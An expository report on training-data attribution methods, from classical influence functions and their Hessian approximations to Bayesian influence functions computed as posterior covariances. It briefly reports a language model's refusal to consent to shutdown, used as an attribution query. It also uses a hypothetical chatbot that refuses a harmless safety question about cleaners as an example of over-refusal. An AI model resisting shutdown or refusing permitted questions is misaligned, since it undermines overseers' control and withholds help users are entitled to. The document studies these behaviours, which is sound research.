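# Bayesian influence functions and attributing model behaviour to training data by posterior sampling

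## The question of which training examples shaped a model's behaviour

Training-data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. A language model gets most of its behaviour from more text than anyone could read, and an attribution method scores each piece of that text for its effect on something the model does. One such method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Its formula contains the inverse of a matrix that, for neural networks, usually has no inverse. Bayesian influence functions replace that inverse with a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together across many slightly altered copies of the model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted them to single large networks in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

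A case from 2026 shows the kind of problem attribution addresses. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and several intermediate versions of OLMo 2 7B, its language model with seven billion adjustable numbers. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared two of those versions in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). The earlier version refused harmful requests, such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The later version had gone through preference training on about 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. It still refused such requests on their own, but it complied far more often when they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a fifty-word limit.

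Some of the 378,000 pairs had presumably caused this. Xiao and Aranguri ranked them all, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference training. The rate of harmful answers on 120 test prompts fell by 63%. When they kept those pairs but swapped the labels, it fell by 78%. The cause was fairly plain from the top-ranked pairs, which had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and labelled the compliant answer as better. The retraining is good evidence about the effect of the 30,000 pairs as a group, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed, which is harder to test.

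### What it means for an example to matter

The opposite fault raises the same question. Suppose a chatbot refuses to say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, although most people ask for their own safety. The first examples to suspect are those in the training data that pair a request mentioning poison with a refusal. One of these examples can be checked by deleting it, retraining from the same starting point, and asking the new model the same question. If the new model is less likely to refuse, the deleted example contributed to the refusal.

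The *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside a network. The *loss* measures how badly the model, with given weights, predicts an example. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, added up over tokens (words or pieces of words). A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The *query* is the input, or input and answer, whose treatment by the model we want to explain. Here it is the question about cleaners together with the refusal. An *observable* is any number we can compute from the weights. It is usually the loss on the query, but it can be another quantity. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied how 200 fine-tuning examples affect refusal in a small Llama model, and measured refusal by the log-probability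 of the words "I can't".

Let $w$ be the weights and $\ell_i(w)$ the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples. The goal of training is to find weights $w^*$ that make the total $\ell_1(w) + \dots + \ell_n(w)$ small. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) starts from leave-one-out retraining, where the goal is to find the weights $w^*_{-i}$ that minimise the total without its $i$-th term. Deleting the example then changes an observable $\phi$ by $\phi(w^*_{-i}) - \phi(w^*)$.

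Deletion is all or nothing. A gentler intervention multiplies each example's loss by a factor $a_i$, so that training minimises $\sum_i a_i \ell_i(w)$. A factor of 1 leaves the example as it was, 0 deletes it, and 2 counts it twice. *Influence* is the rate at which the observable changes as the factor rises from 1:

$$\text{influence of example } i \text{ on } \phi \;=\; \left.\frac{\partial\, \phi(w^*(a))}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a=1}$$

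Here $w^*(a)$ denotes the weights that training would reach with the factors $a$. Deleting an example lowers its factor from 1 to 0, so the effect is roughly minus the influence if the response is close to linear over that range. This is reasonable to expect for one example among millions, but much less safe for 30,000 at once, because the examples can duplicate or counteract each other. An example can also have a low score because the data contain a near-copy of it. Deleting only one of the two then changes little, even if together they had a large effect on the model.

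Papers differ on the sign of an influence. In this report, when the observable is a query's loss, a negative influence means that the example helps, because giving it more emphasis lowers the loss on the query. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same rule. If the loss on the chatbot's refusal is 2.00 and rises to 2.05 when the example is removed, the influence is about −0.05. "Helps" refers only to predicting the query's text, so when that text is an unwanted refusal, the examples that help most are the ones most responsible for it. Kreer and colleagues define influence with this sign but flip it in their plots of single words, where high values mark words that help each other.

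All of this assumes that someone can repeat the training, but investigators often have only the finished model. For that situation, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) treats attribution as a question of how sensitive the model is to each training example. The reference method is to continue training from the finished weights, with some adjustment and averaging, and measure how the outcome depends on each example. The result can differ from the example's effect in the original run, because an example that changed the model early on may make no difference to it at the end. Bayesian influence functions, in the form that Kreer and colleagues use, also start from one set of weights, so their scores are closer to a measure of this sensitivity than to a record of each example's effect during the original training.

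### The cost of retraining, and the alternatives

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail about a successor to OLMo 2 to estimate the cost of leave-one-out retraining. One fine-tuning run of the 32-billion-weight model used 256 H100 processors for 36 hours, or 9,216 processor-hours. At the paper's rate of two dollars per processor-hour, that cost about 18,400 dollars. The whole development, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, took 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost 2.75 million dollars. Multiplying these figures by the number of examples gives the following.

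| Examples to leave out, one at a time | Number | Cost of one retraining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning prompts from the three safety datasets | 86,224 | 18,400 dollars | 1.6 billion dollars |
| All fine-tuning prompts | 2,253,916 | 18,400 dollars | 41.5 billion dollars |
| Documents in the pretraining mix | 3.87 billion | 2.75 million dollars | 10.6 quadrillion dollars |

The cluster could hold four fine-tuning runs at a time, so the second row would take about 2,300 years. The last row is somewhat too high because the 2.75 million dollars include trial runs and evaluations that a repeat could skip, but leaving them out would not change the conclusion. The estimates are also too low in one respect, because a trustworthy answer would take several runs per example. Two training runs on identical data produce different models if the order of the data or the random starting point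 differs, and the effect of one example can easily be smaller than that difference.

Attribution methods fall into three families according to how they deal with this. Retraining methods reduce the computation by training on many random subsets of the data and working out each example's contribution from the results. They come closest to the counterfactual, and *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a survey of the field's methods and uses, recommends them as a check on other methods in small models. They still typically need tens of thousands of training runs, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025); ten thousand of the fine-tuning runs above would cost 184 million dollars. Representation methods compare the internal activity that a training example and a query produce in the network, and give high scores to examples that resemble the query. They need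 little computation, because the model only has to process each text once, but nobody has a clear account of how resemblance relates to what would happen if the example were absent. Gradient methods estimate how training on an example changes the weights, and how that change affects the model's behaviour on the query. They take about as much computation as training on every example under consideration, according to *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun et al., 2025). Classical influence functions are gradient methods. Bayesian influence functions derive from them, but use gradients only to produce the altered copies of the model and calculate the scores from losses.

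The choice of method family affects which examples an investigator examines. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The comparison left out retraining, which takes too much compute, and included two low-compute relatives of the representation methods, one based on separate embedding models and one on shared words. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods that use the same kind of information, but agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and varied with the task. Neither low agreement nor a list of plausible-looking examples can show which method is right, so retraining is still the test, even where it is impractical as an attribution method. In the OLMo 2 case, which included such a test, removing the top 30,000 pairs ranked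 by Goodfire's representation method reduced the harmful behaviour more than removing the gradient method's top 30,000. The representation method took about 12 processor-hours and the gradient method 128. The gradient method did better for the smallest deletion that Xiao and Aranguri tried.

### The loss landscape

The remaining terms describe the loss around a trained model's weights. If the weights are a position on a map, the total training loss is the height of the ground there, though a real network has billions of coordinates instead of two. A *local minimum* is a point with no lower ground nearby. The *gradient* lists the slope along each coordinate. It points straight uphill, and training moves the weights in small steps the other way. At a local minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero, but the individual examples still have gradients, which cancel out. The *Hessian* is the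 matrix of second derivatives. It describes how the ground curves, which is strongly across a narrow gully and weakly along a broad valley.

Along a *flat direction* the curvature is zero, as on the level floor of a trench. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input first by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss on an input of 1 is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ are perfect, but so are $(2, \tfrac12)$ and every other pair whose product is 1, and together these pairs form a trench. At $(1, 1)$ the Hessian is

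$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so a small step that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount meets no curvature, and $H$ has no inverse. A minimum of this sort is *degenerate*. Large networks contain a great many redundancies like this one, which is why the classical formula, with its inverse Hessian, breaks down for them.

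A *posterior* is a probability distribution over weights that favours those with low training loss. In its basic form, the probability density is proportional to $e^{-\text{total loss}}$ multiplied by a factor that reflects prior beliefs about the weights. Each point in the distribution is a complete copy of the model with slightly different weights.

The method draws many such copies and records two losses for each, one on a training example and one on the query. The *covariance* of the two losses is positive if copies with a high loss on the example also tend to have a high loss on the query, and negative if they tend to have a low one. *Correlation* is covariance divided by the spread of each loss, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1 and removes the effect of how widely the losses vary. The Bayesian influence of a training example on a query is minus the covariance of their losses, so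 losses that rise and fall together count as help under the sign rule above.

Singular learning theory is the mathematical study of models whose minima are degenerate. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it and set it out in a 2009 book. Much of textbook statistics assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, so that the posterior shrinks towards a bell shape as data accumulate. Neural networks violate that assumption, and Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out what happens instead. Bayesian influence functions for neural networks grew out of work in this tradition at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and the University of Melbourne. Edmund Lau and colleagues had already found a way to sample weights around a single trained network to measure how degenerate its minimum is. Kreer and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine-learning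 conference ICLR 2026, draw their altered copies from the same kind of distribution. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who conceived the project, considers such techniques to be "on the critical path to safety". He says that the computing resources the new method needs grow more slowly with model size than those of the classical method, but faster with dataset size.

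## Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

The classical influence function uses gradients and curvature at the trained weights to estimate a training example's influence without retraining. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 to describe how far a single observation can shift an estimate. In 1977, Dennis Cook developed a related measure for finding the data points that most affect a linear regression. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017.

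### Deriving the formula

At a minimum of the weighted loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel:

$$\sum_j a_j \nabla \ell_j(w^*(a)) = 0$$

Raising the factor $a_i$ strengthens one example's gradient. The gradients then no longer cancel at the old weights, and the minimum moves to where they do. Differentiating the equation with respect to $a_i$ and setting every factor to 1 gives

$$\nabla \ell_i(w^*) + H\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial a_i} = 0$$

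The first term is the extra slope from example $i$. The second is the change in slope that results from moving, because the Hessian $H$ converts a small step into a change of gradient. If $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that there is exactly one minimum near the old one for small changes in the factors, and that it moves smoothly. We can then solve for the movement and use the chain rule to find its effect on the observable $\phi$:

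$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial a_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(w^*), \qquad \text{influence} = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

The inverse Hessian converts the training example's gradient into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss curves strongly and large where it curves weakly. The dot product of this change with the query's gradient gives the resulting change in the query's loss.

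Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and four training examples, the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from $w$. The total loss is lowest at the mean, 3. Each example contributes a curvature of 1, so $H = 4$. The gradient of the last example is $3 - 6 = -3$, so by the formula $w$ rises by 0.75 per unit of extra weight on that example. Deleting the 6 should therefore lower $w$ by about 0.75. The actual drop is 1, from 3 to 2, because the formula is a linear approximation and $w$ does not change linearly with the example's weight. In this model the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so the error is negligible for large datasets.

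Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian first saves computation, because an investigator does this once and then needs only an inner product with each training example's gradient. Most papers average the training loss instead of summing it, which multiplies every score by $n$ but does not change the ranking.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation requires an isolated minimum, an invertible Hessian at that minimum, and a training run that has reached it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these conditions. Their loss landscapes often have flat or downward-curving directions, and training usually stops before it converges. The gradients in the first equation then don't cancel, so further training would move the weights even with the data unchanged, and the formula omits that movement. If the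 loss curves downward in some direction, the formula tracks a point that isn't a minimum.

Flat directions cause a different problem. Replace the single weight in the example by two weights, $u$ and $v$, and let the model predict $u + v$. The loss on every measurement now depends only on the sum, so every pair with $u + v = 3$ is a minimum. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

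and has no inverse. Giving more weight to the measurement 6 still raises the sum by 0.75 per unit, but the equations don't say how $u$ and $v$ share the increase. This is harmless if the observable also depends only on $u + v$. If the observable is $u$ alone, its influence has no definite value.

The rate of change at zero weight can even be infinite. Suppose training ended at $u = v = 1.5$, and someone adds a new example with the loss $\tfrac12(u - 5)^2$. Moving along the trench doesn't change the loss on the old examples, so any positive weight on the new example, however small, moves the minimum to $u = 5$, $v = -2$.

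One repair is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in its curved directions and ignores the flat ones. *TLXML* (2025), a paper on models that learn how to learn, uses it on the grounds that the position along a flat direction depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. For the measurement 6, the pseudoinverse divides the increase equally between $u$ and $v$. For the new example, it predicts that $u$ rises by only 0.22 per unit of weight, and fails to predict the jump.

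### Damping

The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. A push $g$ in a direction of curvature $h$ then produces a movement of size $g/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $g/h$. This makes little difference in strongly curved directions; for example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the influence of the measurement 6 on the sum is 0.74 instead of 0.75. In a flat direction the movement is $g/\lambda$, so its size depends heavily on the choice of $\lambda$. The influence of the new example on $u$ is 17.7 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 175.2 with $\lambda = 0.01$.

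Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian is the same as adding a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2$, that holds the weights near their trained values during training on the original loss. The damped formula therefore describes a model that starts from the trained weights and adjusts to the new data without moving far. Kreer and colleagues use the same penalty to localize their posterior.

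A small damping term $\lambda$ may not outweigh the Hessian's negative curvature, so most implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. This is the Hessian we would get if the network's outputs were linear in the weights near the trained point, so it includes only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses that curvature is never negative, so $G + \lambda I$ is always invertible.

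The right amount of damping is an empirical question. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that as $\lambda$ grows, agreement with retraining often rises to a single peak and then falls, and proposes a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining. Heavy damping does harm because it suppresses directions of low but nonzero curvature. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that these directions carry much of the useful information. On two small image datasets, they found that restricting the calculation to strongly curved directions made its predictions of retraining clearly worse.

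### Approximating the inverse

Even an invertible matrix can be too large to invert. For a model with seven billion weights, $G$ has 49 quintillion entries. Fortunately, a program can multiply $G$ by a vector without writing the matrix down, at roughly the cost of calculating a gradient. LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used, builds up the product of the inverse and a vector $v$ from repeated multiplications:

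$$r_{j} = v + \big(I - \alpha(G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}v$. Convergence is slower in directions of lower curvature. Ignoring damping, with $\alpha = 0.5$ the error in a direction of curvature 1 falls below one percent in seven steps, but a direction of curvature 0.001 needs about 9,200. Stopping after $J$ steps leaves the weakly curved directions unconverged, and Wang and colleagues show that this acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. The calculation has to be repeated for every query.

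**EK-FAC.** In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided the iteration by giving $G$ a simpler structure, and applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the weight's input multiplied by the gradient at its output. If these two quantities are independent, the block is a *Kronecker product* $A \otimes S$, a matrix containing every entry of $A$ times every entry of $S$. The matrix $A$ holds the average products of pairs of inputs, and $S$ holds the average products of pairs of output gradients. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a block of 281 trillion entries, but $A$ and $S$ have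 only 16.8 million each. Inverting the block requires only the inverses of $A$ and $S$.

The independence assumption is crude, and the "eigenvalue-corrected" step corrects part of the resulting error. It keeps the directions given by $A$ and $S$ but measures the average squared gradient along each one instead of using the value that independence implies. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each of these values. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the mean of that layer's values.

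In the fit phase, which happens once per model, the program runs the model on a sample of text, draws the next tokens from the model's own predictions, and estimates $A$, $S$ and the corrected values from the gradients. In the score phase, it multiplies each query's gradient by the approximate inverse and takes inner products with the gradients of the candidate training sequences. Most of the computation goes into the candidates' gradients, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining corpus. In some searches they kept the 10,000 sequences whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's. In others they compressed the gradients of many queries so that one pass over the training text could score them all.

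One query was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were otherwise unrelated.

Grosse and colleagues included only the multilayer-perceptron layers in these scores, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated attention, embeddings and normalization as fixed. Kreer and colleagues see it as a drawback of EK-FAC that it is restricted to certain layer types and that its assumed structure causes errors that remain however much data is used to fit it.

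**ASTRA**, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects those structural errors by combining EK-FAC with the iterative approach. At each step it multiplies the current estimate by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, calculated on a small batch, and subtracts the product from the query's gradient. It multiplies the difference by the EK-FAC inverse and uses the result to correct the estimate. The first step can reproduce the EK-FAC answer exactly, and later steps improve it. Because the EK-FAC inverse enlarges the steps in weakly curved directions, a few hundred iterations were enough in their experiments, whereas plain iteration can take thousands. ASTRA still depends on $\lambda$ and on the quadratic approximation of the loss, but solves the resulting equations more accurately.

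**TRAK.** Another way to shrink the problem is to shorten the gradients. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are its own gradients. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which cuts it from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving inner products. If $\tilde g_i$ is the shortened gradient of example $i$ and $\tilde g_q$ that of the query, the score is

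$$\tilde g_q^\top \Big(\sum_j \tilde g_j \tilde g_j^\top\Big)^{-1} \tilde g_i \,(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. These are gradients of the model's confidence in the correct answer, so a positive score means that the example helps. The factor $1 - p_i$ reduces the score of examples that the model already gets right. The matrix in the middle is small enough to invert directly, and Park and colleagues note that the same formula follows from influence functions with a Gauss–Newton matrix. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero.

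*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analysed the effect of projecting from $d$ dimensions down to $k$. An example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example shrinks by a factor of order $k/d$, but the theoretical upper bound on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only by a factor of order $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is a hundredth of $d$, the signal falls roughly a hundredfold, while the bound on the noise falls only about tenfold. TRAK may therefore fail to distinguish influential examples from irrelevant ones if $k$ is too small.

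Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended this approach to a model with eight billion weights and all 365 million passages of its pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated, so that a few outlying weights don't dominate. It then shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers and applies a curvature correction based on both the training gradients and the query gradients. Including the query gradients reduces the effect of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, TrackStar scales the vectors to length one and compares them by their inner products.

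The program calculates each passage's vector once and stores it for later queries. The vectors for the whole corpus contain about 24 trillion numbers. Scaling the vectors to length one stops passages with very large gradients from appearing at the top for every query, but it also removes information about the size of the effect, so a TrackStar score can rank passages but can't predict how much a loss would change.

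**Gradient similarity.** The simplest method replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and takes the inner product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. Apart from the sign and the step size, this is the change in the query's loss after one small training step on the example. It is also the limit of very heavy damping, since $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows. Omitting the inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, and the query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. An example with gradient $(10, 0)$ gets a similarity of 10, and an example with gradient $(0, 1)$ gets 1. With the inverse Hessian, their influences are −0.1 and −1, so the second example lowers the query's loss ten times as much as the first. Grosse and colleagues found that the sequences ranked highest by gradient similarity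 had no noticeable relation to the query.

### The case for influence functions

Influence functions often predict leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked where the mismatch comes from and separated five sources:

- Retraining starts from random weights, but influence functions describe a change around the finished ones.
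- Damping holds the weights near their trained values.
- The original training run had not converged, so retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response by a straight line.
- The numerical solution is inexact.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they examined. Bae and colleagues consider these to be differences between two quantities, not errors in calculating one, and they defined the other quantity precisely. The *proximal Bregman response* is the set of weights that minimises

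$$\frac1n \sum_j D_j(w, w^s) \;+\; \epsilon\, \ell_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w^s\rVert^2$$

where $w^s$ are the finished weights, converged or not. The term $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on example $j$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. For the losses in common use, minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions in place of the original labels. When $\epsilon$ is zero, $w^s$ is the exact minimum by construction. The curvature there is $G + \lambda I$, so the steps of the classical derivation give $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(w^s)$ as the rate at which the weights move. The damped Gauss–Newton formula, which looked like a patched version of the original, is the exact influence for this modified problem.

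For the chatbot that refuses the question about cleaners, one would adjust the trained model to fit a suspect training example slightly less well, while keeping its other answers and its weights as close as possible to the originals. The proximal Bregman response shows whether this adjustment makes the refusal less likely.

Bae and colleagues tested this by removing 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of several handwritten-digit classifiers. For a small fully connected network, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with further training from the finished weights, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81.

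The interpretation has become common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula, which it says performs poorly in practice. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates of the influence of groups of examples against the full response, without the straight-line approximation. The approximation matters more for groups, since Bae and colleagues saw its error rise sharply as they removed more data.

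A high correlation with the proximal Bregman response shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the response is the quantity an investigator needs. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on the exact result of retraining. That seems right for mislabelled data, where a person can check each candidate, but less convincing if the aim is to learn whether a model would have acquired a behaviour without certain data. Grosse and colleagues, who also interpret influence functions as approximating the proximal Bregman response, expect them to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits in the network.

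Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, connect influence functions to the original training run. They start from *unrolled differentiation*, which tracks step by step through a run how sensitive the weights are to one example's factor. At each step, the curvature of the current batch modifies the sensitivity accumulated so far, and the example's own gradient adds to it if the example is in the batch. They proved, without assuming a unique minimum, that if the run approaches a set of local minima, the sensitivity converges to the influence function with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse, plus a component along the flat directions. That component depends on the history of the run, and the influence function doesn't capture it.

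The theorem allows a non-convex loss, but it requires the learning rate to shrink suitably, training to approach the minima fast enough, and the example's gradient to have no component along the flat directions at those minima. In the model that predicts $u + v$, the four measurements satisfy the last condition, but the new example that depends on $u$ alone does not, and its sensitivity grows without limit as training continues. The sensitivity should also diverge if the run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

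In a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predictions. Language models are much larger, and their training usually stops well before convergence, so it is uncertain how closely the limit describes them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest that the low correlations with leave-one-out retraining are partly noise, because random differences between training runs can hide the effect of one example.

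Kreer and colleagues write that influence functions "break down" for modern networks. This is true of the formula with the exact Hessian, which is undefined at a degenerate minimum, but the damped Gauss–Newton version is defined for any network and approximates a well-defined local response. In controlled tests on small language models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the damped version's high-scoring examples were relevant on average, though they didn't always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question. In flat directions, however, the score still depends on $\lambda$ more than on the loss. For example, a loss of $w^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum, as a constant loss does, although it rises steeply a short distance away. The Hessian at the minimum is the same in both cases, so damping treats them identically. Telling them apart requires evaluating the loss at some distance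 from the trained weights.

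## Influence as a covariance over nearby models

A score that reflects the loss some distance from the trained weights needs more than one model. The Bayesian influence function therefore measures how the average of an observable over the posterior changes when one training example gets more weight.

### Deriving the identity

As before, each training example has a factor $a_j$ that multiplies its loss. The posterior density is

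$$p_a(w) = \frac{1}{Z(a)}\; e^{-\sum_j a_j \ell_j(w)}\,\pi(w), \qquad Z(a) = \int e^{-\sum_j a_j \ell_j(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw$$

where $\pi(w)$ is the prior and $Z(a)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior average of an observable $\phi$ is a ratio of two integrals:

$$\mathbb{E}_a[\phi] = \frac{N(a)}{Z(a)}, \qquad N(a) = \int \phi(w)\, e^{-\sum_j a_j \ell_j(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw$$

The factor $a_i$ appears only in the exponent, so differentiating either integral with respect to $a_i$ multiplies its integrand by $-\ell_i(w)$. The quotient rule then gives

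$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_a[\phi]}{\partial a_i} = -\mathbb{E}_a[\phi\,\ell_i] + \mathbb{E}_a[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}_a[\ell_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}_a(\phi, \ell_i)$$

With every factor set to 1, this is the Bayesian influence of example $i$ on $\phi$. The only technical step is moving the derivative inside the integral. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) gives a mild condition for this, roughly that the integrands stay below a fixed function with a finite integral as the factor varies. The derivation doesn't need a minimum, a gradient or a Hessian.

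A posterior with only three copies of a model shows why a covariance appears. Suppose the copies are equally probable and the training example's factor rises from 1 to 1.1. Each copy's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1\,\ell_i}$, and then all three are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Copy | Loss on the example | Loss on the query | Probability, factor 1 | Probability, factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
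| A | 1 | 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 0.333 | 0.301 |

Probability moves from copy C, which predicts the example badly, to copy A, which predicts it well. Copy A also has the lowest loss on the query, so the average query loss falls from 3.000 to 2.918. The covariance between the losses on the example and the query is 0.833, so changing the factor by 0.1 should lower the average query loss by 0.083. The actual fall is 0.082.

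For the chatbot that won't say which cleaners are dangerous to mix, a suspect training example supports the refusal if the copies that best predict the example also give the refusal the highest probability.

The identity is exact, but it describes an average over a distribution of models, and an investigator usually has one trained model. It gives the data's effect on that model only to the extent that training responds to the data as the posterior average does. Kreer and colleagues regard their method as a special case of the distributional attribution proposed by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, with a posterior in place of the distribution of models that repeated training would produce. The identity does not guarantee that these two distributions are alike.

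### From case sensitivity to poscosea

Bayesian statisticians knew the identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Giordano and colleagues trace versions of it to Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in 1986. Some early work concerned the prior instead of the data. *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations* (Gustafson, 1996), for example, studied how posterior averages respond to small changes in the prior.

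In *Case Influence Analysis in Bayesian Inference*, Bradlow and Zaslavsky (1997) measured the influence of individual observations, which statisticians call cases. They reweighted draws from the posterior for the full dataset to imitate deleting each observation in turn. This is the calculation in the table above, with the factor lowered to 0 instead of raised to 1.1. For a very small change in the factor, the calculation reduces to the covariance.

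In *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, Millar and Stewart (2007) used fractional weights for observations. They noted that the reweighted distribution is generally only a "quasi-posterior", because no sampling process produces, say, 1.1 observations, and they gave a simple condition under which it is still a proper probability distribution. They also proposed measuring how strongly an observation affects the whole posterior by the variance of its log-likelihood. Since the loss is minus the log-likelihood, this variance is the size of an example's Bayesian influence on its own loss.

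The same variance appears in singular learning theory. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (2010) estimates a model's loss on new data by adding a penalty to its average training loss. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) points out that the penalty is the average of these variances across the training examples. An example with a large influence on its own loss therefore accounts for a large share of the estimated gap between training loss and loss on new data.

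Variational Bayes, a fast way to approximate a posterior, often gets averages right but covariances wrong. Giordano and colleagues calculated how the approximate averages respond to small changes in the model, then used the identity in reverse to get the covariances from those responses.

Giordano and Broderick (2024), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, estimated how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. The usual approach, the bootstrap, refits the model to many resampled datasets. Giordano and Broderick instead calculated each observation's covariance score from a single set of posterior draws and used the spread of the scores to estimate the variation. They proved that this works for large datasets if the model has a fixed number of parameters and a single best fit with positive curvature in every direction. They found that the estimate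 is generally inconsistent if the number of parameters grows with the data, although the error can be small in practice.

Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, arranged the covariances of all pairs of observations in a matrix, $W$, and studied its structure. In one example, he fitted a two-parameter curve to the lifespans of 59 women in ancient Egypt, estimated from their bones. The matrix has 59 rows, but only two of its eigenvalues are appreciably different from zero, one for each parameter, so the observations influence one another in essentially two independent ways. The stronger of the two depends most on the oldest women.

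In August 2026, Ohkubo and Iba released poscosea, an R package that calculates these scores for ecologists (*PosCoSeA*). Its inputs are posterior draws of the quantity of interest and each observation's log-likelihood at each draw. They tested the method by fitting a deliberately misspecified model to simulated counts. For datasets of 50, 100 and 200 observations, they deleted each observation in turn, refitted the model and compared the changes with the covariance scores. The rank correlation averaged about 0.98 over 100 repetitions.

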